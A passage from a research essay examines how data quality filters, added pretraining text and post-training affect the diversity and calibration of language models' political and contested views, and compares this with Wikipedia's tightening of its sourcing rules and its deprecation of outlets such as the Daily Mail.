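Steering shifts the model's internal activity, while it writes, along a direction associated with toxicity. It can also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model damaged prediction by about the same amount, but toxicity was 19.8 in the clean model and 8.2 in the 4chan model. The 4chan model was therefore easier to correct. Steering helped most at around 10% 4chan text and helped less when the team added more.

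Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with few toxic examples has no clear internal representation of toxicity. A model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and if it has more concepts than dimensions, some of those directions must overlap. The team measures the entanglement of a concept i as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) and v(j) are directions of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another concept. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern dropped sharply as the team added more examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informal speech, steering away from one will also disturb the other.

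Rare opinions might have the same problem. A model trained on only a few pages by libertarians might confuse their position with ordinary conservatism and give a conservative's view when a user asked for a libertarian's. Removing libertarian pages would then harm the model's ability to state the view well, the third sense of holding a view, more than it changed the default answer. This is only a guess, because the experiment covered one trait in a small model. 4chan posts also differ from C4 pages in slang and subject, and the models trained on them had more text in total, so toxicity may not be the only cause of the improvement.

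### Adding text that expresses a view

The strongest evidence that training text can change a model's political answers comes from adding text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta, on Chinese text. They used three sets of documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted; other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date; and a random sample of Chinese web pages, minus those that closely matched state-coordinated text.

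The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and used the same English examples to train each copy to answer questions. They then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had the same question-answering training but no added Chinese documents, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new model's answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it chose that answer nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the model's answers more favourable, but less so.

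A win rate doesn't measure how much an answer changed, since it counts a slight difference in tone the same as a reversal. But some answers did reverse. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said no and called China a democracy. When trained instead on the same number of matched state-media articles, it called China's system a hybrid, and when trained on ordinary web pages, it still called China an autocracy. Since the scripted and state-media articles covered the same events, how the scripted articles described those events must have mattered as well as the subject.

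These results concern the model's default answers. Waight and colleagues didn't test whether it could still argue against the government on request, or how its answers varied when someone repeated a question. The scripted articles had their largest effects on answers in Chinese and smaller effects in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters or word pieces with Chinese. They also affected answers in English. A model can therefore have different default answers to the same question in different languages, and removing pages in one language may leave its answers in another almost unchanged.

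Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing the language of each question. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions that weren't about China. Training text could explain this, but developers may also train models to behave differently in different languages.

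### Why adding late differs from removing early

Adding text that expresses a view at the end of training probably has a larger effect than removing the same text at the start. Waight and colleagues point out that a model tends to retain what it was trained on last, because later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. They trained their model on the scripted articles after everything else except the question-answering examples. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be spread among an enormous number of other pages.

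The scripted articles were also the only text in that phase of training. In CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset, the team found that 1.6% of Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated text. The share was higher among pages mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, at 3% to 24%. Removing every page that shared such passages would still leave at least three-quarters of the pages mentioning each leader or institution.

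Removal also can't lower a view's share of the training text by more than the share it started with. Suppose that 100 pages discuss the minimum wage and 10 of them make the café owner's argument. Adding 80 more pages that make it raises its share from 10% to 50%. Removing 5 of the original 10 lowers it to 5.3%, and removing all 10 lowers it to zero. If a model answers in proportion to its training text, adding the pages could make her argument the default answer, while removing 5 would only make an already rare answer less common. Removing text that expresses the default view changes the default more easily when that view has only a narrow lead.

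The same experiment gives a rough idea of what removing state text might achieve. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to the government, even though the team had excluded documents that closely matched state-coordinated text. The remaining pages may repeat official views in other words, or they may discuss China more favourably than English pages do. Either way, removing the most obvious examples of a view may leave much of its influence in place. However, Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before this experiment, so the result may not apply to a model that already knows a language well.

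### Counting the claims a model makes

Even if models express a narrow range of views, filtering may not be the cause. The largest count of what models say comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each. Another language model then divided the answers into about 70 million separate claims. The team grouped claims that had the same meaning and calculated a diversity score for each topic:

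D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. Two claims at 50% each score 2, while two at 95% and 5% score only 1.2.

A source with many rare claims takes more sampling to cover, so taking equal numbers of claims from each source would underestimate its diversity. The team instead estimated how much of each source's full range it had sampled, then reduced the samples so that this share was the same for every source. In checks, about 14% of the ungrouped claims examined should have been in an existing group.

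For comparison, the team analysed the top 40 Google results for each topic. These scored 3,110 on average, while the best system, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The real gap is probably larger, because the team could not fully correct for how much of the web's range it had missed. Newer versions of the models, though, generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family from China.

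Wright and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. In their regression, medium-sized models scored about 910, while small models scored 219 points higher and large models 186 points lower. They suspect that large models memorise more and so answer more consistently. Models in the same family usually learn from similar text, so filtering is unlikely to explain this difference.

Retrieval, which gives a model relevant paragraphs from a web search before it answers, raised the model's score by 657 points from an average of about 940. A model can therefore repeat claims it wouldn't offer by default when given the text. Retrieval could restore a view that a filter had removed, but only if the search finds pages expressing it. Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

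This score measures something close to the spread of a model's answers, although it comes from many different requests rather than one repeated question. It counts distinct claims, not positions in a dispute, so ten different facts about the Berlin Wall raise it even if they all support one interpretation. Ten different errors also raise it, so a web search could score higher than a model partly because web pages contain more false claims. Because none of the 27 systems was a base model, the gap could come from the training text, the way models learn from it, or post-training.

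### Narrowing after pretraining

Post-training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the pretraining text stays the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all derived from one base model. Across 15 kinds of task, they sampled 16 answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

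The "Think" versions first learned from worked reasoning by two other AI models. The "Instruct" versions started from the first Think version and learned from answers by a wider range of models. Both were then trained on preference judgments and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

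| Version | Example answers | Preference judgments | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The quality filters can't explain these losses, because every version began with the same pretraining. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers still contradicted each other fairly often, so they didn't necessarily all take one side. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less, which suggests that its stances had narrowed as well.

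Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. The loss among correct answers accounted for 83% of the fall in variety on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. They couldn't separate the two for contested questions, which have no correct answers to compare. Base models also go off topic more than assistants do, so part of their extra variety may be of little value.

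A model's answers can become less varied without the model losing the ability to give other ones. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained the older model GPT-2 on preference judgments to make it less toxic. They found that the training bypassed what the model had learned in pretraining rather than removing it, and that a simple change brought the toxic behaviour back. By the same logic, an assistant that always defends one side of a dispute may still be able to argue the other, but it may not be able to if it never read the other side's arguments.

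Filtering and post-training could both narrow the range of views a model holds. Suppose a filter leaves a base model with 80% of the diversity it would otherwise have had, and post-training then keeps 34% of that. The finished assistant has about 27% of the original diversity, and someone who tested only the assistant might blame the filter for a loss that came mostly from post-training. Karouzos and colleagues measured only the effect of post-training, because they had no base model trained on unfiltered text.

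The Think versions learned their answers from just two other models and lost a lot of diversity, which suggests that training on a narrow choice of text can make a model less diverse. The first Instruct version recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity after training on answers from more sources. But models imitate example answers much more directly than they imitate pretraining web pages, so a quality filter that still leaves text by millions of authors would probably have a weaker effect.

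Pretraining and post-training can also interact. In the 4chan experiment, adding toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it made the model less toxic after training on preference judgments. A trial that compared only base models would have found the opposite of the effect on the finished assistants. To measure a quality filter's effect on opinions, researchers would need to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training and test both models before and after it.

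## Does filtering make a model misjudge how contested a question is?

If filtering removes part of one side's text from the training data, a model might still describe both sides of a dispute but treat the question as more settled than it is. This would be a failure of calibration, which researchers measure differently depending on whether a question has an answer key.

### Confidence and accuracy

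Researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy when questions have an answer key. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. A calibrated model's most common answer would be right on 70% of questions with that confidence, so a model that is right on only 60% of them is overconfident.

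Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues think this follows from how pretraining works. A model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could predict text better by giving its top answers less probability. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated once no easy improvements of this kind remain, but they assumed that training tends to make those improvements.

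Developers almost certainly filtered these models' training text, so filtering doesn't seem to prevent good calibration on factual questions. But the argument implies only that a model will be calibrated to text like its training text. If a filter has changed how often each answer appears in that text, the model should match the changed frequencies.

Post-training can worsen this kind of calibration. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly close to the base model, while the version also trained on preference judgments was badly calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found them overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

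Further training can also improve calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results in biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time. But the probabilities they gave were too low, and overall were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. An open model the team trained with a penalty for inaccurate probabilities did much better. A model's poor calibration therefore needn't come from its pretraining text.

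### Spread and target

On a contested question, researchers have to compare the spread of the model's answers with a target, such as public opinion, expert opinion or the published literature. If the question has two possible answers, the error is the difference, in percentage points, between the share the model gives one answer and that answer's share in the target.

Whether a filter seems to improve or worsen a model's judgment can depend on the target the model is compared with. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled on whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. Five of the nine justices sided with the Catholic diocese that had sued. A later survey measured public opinion on the same case. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered text sides with the diocese in 75% of its answers, and one trained on filtered text does so in 55%.

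| Target | Share siding with the diocese | Error of the unfiltered model (points) | Error of the filtered model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All survey respondents | 53.6% | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| Republicans | 77.4% | 2.4 | 22.4 |
| Democrats | 29.0% | 46.0 | 26.0 |
| Supreme Court justices | 55.6% | 19.4 | 0.6 |

Filtering has improved the model's calibration to the public as a whole but made its calibration to Republicans much worse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that even a list of acceptable positions depends on who wrote it and who judged the positions defensible.

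The published literature is easier to collect than experts' opinions, but the balance of views in it changes over time. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to trace the debate over what causes high-temperature superconductivity. Support for the rival explanations differed between families of materials, and an explanation that dominated early on later became one of several competing hypotheses. A model whose views matched the balance across every paper ever published on the subject would give too much weight to the old consensus.

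### The cost of shrinking a minority view

If a base model reproduces how often each continuation occurs, then a filter that cuts a minority view from 20% to 13% of the documents should cut its probability to match. This is the earlier case of a filter that keeps minority pages at six-tenths of the majority's rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new spread q is from the old spread p:

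D = Σ p ln(p / q) = 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.13) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.87) ≈ 0.019 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The result is the average extra penalty, per answer, for predicting an 80–20 split as 87–13, and it is small. Someone sampling answers from an 80–20 source would need about 160 of them, on average, before the evidence favoured 80–20 over 87–13 by 20 to 1. If the filter cut the minority view to 5%, the divergence would be 0.14 nats, and if the model gave that view no probability, it would be infinite.

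Real models follow frequency only roughly. In his experiments with contradictory mathematics, Krestnikov also varied how common the correct solutions were. When they made up 50%, 33% and 20% of the solutions to each problem and the rest were random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave them 56%, 45% and 36% of the probability, a slower fall than in their frequency. Frequency mattered more when the errors followed a single consistent rule. When that rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons. Two sides of a real dispute are more like two consistent rules than like a rule and random errors.

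Models can also learn from their training text that an answer is in doubt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers. Models trained on the conflicting versions were less certain of the answer than models trained on only one version. Pham and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that models are less certain about disputable facts than about fixed ones. If a filter removed most of one side's pages, a model would probably become more certain of the other side's answer.

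But not every page influences a model equally. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), researchers trained models on texts that gave conflicting facts, and the models favoured the facts in texts that were more formal and had fewer spelling mistakes. The café owner's blog post may therefore have had less influence than a newspaper article even before filtering. If so, a filter that discards posts like hers would reduce her view's probability by less than you would expect from the number of pages lost.

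### Is the unfiltered web the right comparison?

The 0.019 nats is the distance from the unfiltered web, which is not a sample of informed opinion. Someone who posts every day is counted hundreds of times, and most experts never write about their subject online. A filter that favours expert text might therefore bring a model's spread of views closer to that of experts. This is plausible for the educational classifier, which more than tripled the share of academic writing in Wettig and colleagues' comparison.

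Whether the same cut helps or harms depends on how many experts hold the view.

| Share of experts holding the view | Divergence before filtering (view at 20%) | Divergence after filtering (view at 13%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.019 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.099 |

The filter improves the model's calibration to expert opinion if fewer than about 16% of experts hold the dissenting view, and worsens it otherwise. Almost no experts dissent on a settled question, so removing dissenting pages nearly always helps. On a contested question, a developer would need a survey of experts to know whether removing them helps.

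Expert text is also slanted, since papers mostly report positive conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources to reduce misinformation. A filter that favours such sources could have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

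The opposite mistake, treating a settled question as contested, seems less common. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they didn't shift to false balance when the user was sceptical.

### Models and public opinion

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models and their post-trained versions with a survey of American opinion on the economy, using 59 questions with four possible answers each. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual respondents, and the researchers tallied the answers. In the other, the models stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the survey's.

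| Model | Error of sampled answers | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

By this measure, the base models' sampled answers were hardly closer to public opinion than an even split across the answer options. They did better on a second measure, which gives partial credit for answers next to the right one on the scale. The survey dates from 2019, so some of the error may come from changes in opinion since then.

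The possible effect of a filter looks small compared with these errors. Cutting a view from 20% to 13% would change this measure by at most 0.07, whereas the base models were off by about 0.25 and post-training added 0.12 to 0.20. A filter could still matter more on particular questions, or if several filtering steps all reduced the same view's share.

Llama 2, an older model, gave similar results in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025). Measured against opinion surveys, the base version had an error of 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from giving every answer an equal share. The chat version had an error of 0.308. Training the base version on survey results cut its error to 0.106.

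Post-training seems to do more damage to a model's ability to vary its answers than to its knowledge of how opinions vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce answers in fixed proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. Olmo 2's average error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. In another family of models, further pretraining on code caused no such rise.

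Jang and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as 100 invented Americans. When GPT-4o was asked the same question 50 times as the same person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The combined answers of the 100 invented Americans had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the percentages directly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also found that a model's stated percentages fit the shape of human opinion better than its answer probabilities do.

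A filter could therefore affect the two measures differently. A model can learn how opinion is divided from a single news report about a poll, and a quality filter may well keep that report while discarding many of the pages where people express those opinions. The model would then state the right percentages even though its own answers had become more one-sided.

### Respondents or training text?

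Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested whether models' answers are closer to public opinion or to their training text. They asked eight post-trained models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, including the one on religious gatherings, and collected 30 answers per case from each model. They also searched five training corpora for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate how far each document supported the court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

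Only two versions of Olmo were trained on exactly the corpus that the team examined, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma's ratings (0.63 and 0.57) but not significantly with the survey. Most of the other models also failed to match the respondents. The views in training text can differ greatly from public opinion. About 79% of respondents agreed with the court that states may execute people by lethal injection, while the documents in Dolma were somewhat against it, with an average rating of 2.25.

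The match may just reflect a lean that most web text shares, as may the correlations that Ceron and colleagues found. GPT-4o's answers also matched Dolma significantly better than they matched people, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations with a version of its training text (0.53) and with Democratic respondents (0.48) were too close to tell apart.

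The method also can't show whether a model misjudges how contested a case is. An average rating of 3 could mean that every document is neutral, or that half are strongly in favour and half strongly against.

### Disagreement among experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches a confidence level to many statements in its reports, based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed these labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time. Three educated non-experts scored 36.2%, and guessing would give 25%.

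Most of the models overstated the experts' confidence, especially for statements the IPCC had labelled low or medium confidence. Models trained on text with doubters' writing removed would probably do this, but post-training could also cause it, and Lacombe and colleagues didn't examine any training text. Giving a model more time to reason made it more overconfident. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its accuracy to 89.3%, perhaps partly because the labelled reports are online.

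Simulations of individual experts reproduce averages better than disagreement. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had answered a questionnaire on whether science describes the world as it really is. The simulated experts' average views were within a few percentage points of the real ones, but each simulated expert was more consistent. Fewer of them held mixed views, such as insisting that electrons exist while doubting that physics reveals the true nature of the world. The model received a description of each person's background and beliefs, which made the averages easier to match.

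How much a model's simulated survey answers vary can depend heavily on how much information it has about each respondent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated company finance chiefs' answers to a survey about their optimism. The simulated answers varied only 0.26 times as much as the real ones for first-time respondents, but 0.90 times as much for some others about whom the model had more past data. A narrow spread can therefore result from a vague prompt as well as from narrow training text.

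### An experiment that varies the filter

No published study seems to have measured either kind of calibration with and without a quality filter. The studies above didn't vary a quality filter, and the few trials that did measured other things, such as toxicity.

A proper test would train several base models on equal amounts of text from the same raw crawl. One would learn from unfiltered pages and the others from pages chosen by different quality filters, with at least two training runs for each. The researchers would choose perhaps 50 contested questions on which both experts and the public have been surveyed, and add some settled questions and some factual ones with an answer key. They would also label the documents on each contested question by the view they express, before and after filtering, to calculate the retention rates r_min and r_maj for the minority and majority views.

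They could then estimate how closely the models follow the filter:

change in the log odds of a minority answer = β × ln(r_min / r_maj)

If β is 1, a view declines in the models' answers in proportion to the pages it lost. A value near 0 would mean that the remaining pages make up for the loss, and a value above 1 would mean that the view declines more in the answers than in the data. To detect that one model expresses a view 20% of the time and another 13%, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 440 answers per model to each question. With 30 answers, as in the Supreme Court study, they would expect six minority answers from one model and four from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

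The researchers would have to name their target for each question before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever survey made the filter look good or bad. They should also ask each model to state how opinion is divided on each question, and run all the tests before and after post-training.

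## What happened to accuracy and dissent when Wikipedia restricted its sources?

Until someone runs such an experiment, human institutions that select for quality provide a longer record of how selection affects dissent. The English Wikipedia is especially informative because its volunteer editors tightened their sourcing rules over about 20 years, and almost every edit and argument from that period is public.

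### How the rules work

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check what an article says against a reliable source, and a related policy forbids editors from adding their own research. The "neutral point of view" policy requires editors to cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's support in those sources. Editors call this due weight. A guideline from 2007 helps them decide when a minority view is so far from the mainstream that they should treat it as a fringe theory instead of one side of a debate.

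An editor couldn't cite the café owner's post as evidence about the minimum wage, because she published it herself. If a respected newspaper interviewed her, the editor could cite the newspaper.

Under these rules, when editors choose which sources to allow, they also affect which views an article includes. Suppose ten outlets report on a dispute, six supporting one side and four the other. If editors rate three of those four unreliable, the minority's share of the usable sources falls from 40% to 14%. If they rate all four unreliable, they no longer have to mention any disagreement and can state the majority's claim as fact.

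In 2018 Wikipedia editors started a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, of outlets whose reliability they had repeatedly debated. It rates each one as generally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (almost never acceptable) or blacklisted, or notes that editors couldn't agree. According to the list, the ratings only summarise earlier discussions, and context still matters. An editor may cite a poor source for routine facts about the source itself, and a good newspaper may be a poor source on a highly technical subject.

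*Archive 353* (2021) of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard contains a typical discussion. An editor asked colleagues to rate NewsBlaze, a news site used 348 times in articles, by choosing one of four options from generally reliable to deprecated. NewsBlaze's founders wanted to cover news that the mainstream media neglects. If editors reject a site like that for poor accuracy, they may also lose stories that nobody else reports.

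### The *Daily Mail* decision

In 2017 the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became the first source that Wikipedia's editors formally deprecated. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page cites its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". An editor in the noticeboard's *Archive 404* (2023) recalled claims that the paper had repeatedly made up quotes. Opponents replied that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* suspected in an editorial that Wikipedia's editors had deprecated the paper just because they disliked its opinions. Wikipedia's editors confirmed the decision in 2018, and by September 2021 they had deprecated 38 more sources.

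Wikipedia's rules generally prohibit citing the *Daily Mail*, except for uncontroversial facts about the newspaper itself. According to an archived copy of the deprecated sources page, registered editors who try to cite it may see an automatic warning, and software may undo the edit if the person isn't logged in. Blacklisting is a separate measure that blocks links to a site and is used mostly against spam.

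Deprecation covers a newspaper's true stories as well as its false ones. In the noticeboard's *Archive 365* (2021), one editor argued that this does little harm, because someone else will probably have published any fact that belongs in an encyclopedia. Another was furious that a colleague was deleting citations on sight. A later discussion in *Archive 405* includes a counterexample to the first editor's argument. Editors rate the *New York Post* unreliable for most purposes, but one pointed out that its transit reporting included a series on waste at the Long Island Rail Road that other local papers hadn't covered.

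### Did the articles become more accurate?

The longest record of Wikipedia's sourcing comes from Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. Three members of the team worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They examined every human revision of 20,000 random articles and of the 10,000 most-viewed ones between 2010 and 2020, and calculated two scores for each:

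reference need = 1 − (sentences with a citation / sentences that need one)

reference risk = citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources / all citations

Both counts in the first formula cover only sentences that a classifier identified as needing a citation. Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, and by the end more than 60% of these sentences had a citation. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. It began to fall in 2016 for the most-viewed articles and in 2018, the year the list began, for the random ones.

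Listing a source as deprecated or blacklisted seems to have led editors to remove citations to it sooner. Among the citations they removed, the median lifespan was 146 days in the year before the listing and 45 days in the year after. The share of articles citing any deprecated or blacklisted source fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in 2022.

However, these figures mostly show that editors follow their own list. If the list misjudged an outlet, deleting its citations would still count as an improvement. Baigutanova and colleagues also counted citations to the 791 websites on an outside list of false, misleading, clickbait and satirical news. The share of articles citing at least one of these sites was 0.65% both before and after, so the clean-up didn't noticeably extend to doubtful sites the editors hadn't rated. The team didn't check whether a cited source supports the sentence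 citing it, or whether that sentence is true.

Counting errors would be a more direct test. The essay *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of the Crowd* recounts a comparison in which reviewers found an average of four errors per Wikipedia article and three per article in the expert-written *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. *Britannica* published a long rebuttal of the methods. The comparison also predates the *Daily Mail* decision by more than a decade, so it can't show what the source ratings achieved. Repeating it with old and new versions of the same articles would give a much better idea of whether the falsehood rate fell.

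### How dissenting editors left

Articles on fringe subjects changed a great deal. A political scientist read the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, as they stood at the end of each year from 2001 to 2020. They rated each version on a five-point scale. At one end, the article presents the fringe view as normal and includes no criticism. In the middle, it stresses the mainstream view but includes the other side's response. At the far end, it states the mainstream view as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe view.

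Older articles moved towards the critical end of the scale, newer ones tended to start there, and none became more favourable to the fringe view. The early article on homeopathy reported what advocates and critics each said. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific.

The neutrality policy's central requirement had stayed the same, but editors had come to interpret it differently. The researcher traced the change through archived arguments, votes and disciplinary cases. In 2005 and 2006, Wikipedia's elected arbitrators ruled on long-running disputes over climate change and pseudoscience, and mostly sanctioned editors sympathetic to the fringe views. Experienced editors then wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medicine, which gave the winning side stronger arguments in later disputes. Some of the losing editors broke the new rules and were banned, while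 others gave up or adapted.

Each departure made the next dispute harder for those who stayed. Wikipedia limits how often one person may undo other people's edits, so a lone editor facing five opponents reaches the limit first. Experienced editors also know the rules better and are more likely to become administrators, who can block others. In a sample of contested votes across the encyclopedia, editors who took the fringe side later left at a higher rate than their opponents. The researcher argues that these editors had stopped earlier attempts to ban sources, and that the *Daily Mail* vote succeeded because many of them had left by then.

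This account depends on one researcher's reading of the articles and of the editors' views, but the alternative explanations fit the evidence less well. The political shocks of 2016 can't have started the change, because it began long before them. The rules alone didn't make it inevitable either, since the Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules but has treated false history as credible.

Newcomers also pick up the prevailing standards from experienced editors. Baigutanova and colleagues compared similar edits by newcomers who had worked on the same article on the same day as an experienced editor and newcomers who hadn't. On random articles, the first group's later edits left the share of risky references almost unchanged on average, while the second group's raised it by 0.4 percentage points. The same process could spread both good habits and a shared idea of which opinions are acceptable.

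On settled questions, the change probably made articles more accurate and better calibrated. A reader of the early homeopathy article might have thought scientists were evenly divided. But the researcher grouped supporters of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories with conservatives, because the two groups often took the same side in these disputes. If conservative editors left along with believers in homeopathy, articles on contested political questions may also have lost people who would have noticed a missing argument. We can't tell from these 63 articles whether this happened, because the researcher chose them for their links to fringe ideas.

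The ratings can also remove a dispute from an article. Suppose the *New York Times*, which editors rate as reliable, calls a claim a conspiracy theory, and the *New York Post* disagrees. Editors once would have attributed each opinion to its newspaper. Now they can drop the *Post* and state as fact that the claim is a conspiracy theory. That is an improvement if the *Times* is right and the question is settled, but it misleads readers if informed people still disagree.

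### The politics of the cited news

The news that Wikipedia cites leans left. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, used a dataset of 29.3 million citations from May 2020. They scored each outlet by the politics of its Facebook audience:

score = −2 × (very liberal share) − 1 × (liberal share) + 1 × (conservative share) + 2 × (very conservative share)

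An outlet whose whole audience is very liberal would score −2. The roughly 4.9 million citations the team could score averaged −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The lean was similar across subjects, though slightly weaker for sport.

If left-leaning outlets were more reliable, a preference for reliable sources would produce this lean. To test that, Yang and Colavizza ran a regression that included reliability ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and adjusted for subject. The table shows the predicted score at each level of reliability, calculated by adding the regression's coefficients together, before any adjustment for subject.

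| Reliability of the outlet | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Very high | −0.40 |
| High | −0.65 |
| Mostly factual | −0.56 |
| Mixed | −0.76 |
| Low | −0.47 |
| Very low | −0.49 |

Cited outlets lean left at every level of reliability, and the lean does not steadily grow or shrink as reliability rises. The full statistical model explains less than 5% of the variation in political score. *The Guardian*, which the website rated as mixed, accounted for more than half of the citations to outlets with very liberal audiences.

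Reliability therefore doesn't explain the lean, but the regression can't show that editors prefer left-leaning outlets, because it compares cited outlets only with each other. If most of the outlets that publish usable news have liberal audiences, an editor who chose at random would produce a similar average. To detect a preference, researchers would have to compare how often editors cite left- and right-leaning outlets that are equally reliable and publish similar amounts of news. An audience's politics are also an imperfect guide to what an article says. And because the data come from a single month, they don't show whether the ratings made the lean stronger.

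The wording of articles may have become more balanced even though the sources lean left. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured slant by counting phrases typical of one political side. According to Yang and Colavizza's summary of that work, Wikipedia's early liberal slant declined over time. Greenstein and Zhu later compared Wikipedia with *Britannica* and found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased. They credit the number of contributors. If they are right, losing editors from one side could slow or reverse the improvement.

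*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), by Feng Shi and colleagues, also suggests this. Yang and Colavizza cite it for the view that controversies between editors ultimately lead to better articles. If that is right, dissenting editors can improve an article even when they lose the argument, because they force the others to find better sources. Filtering training data has no equivalent, because the pages aren't revised in response to each other.

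### Political bias or a test of accuracy?

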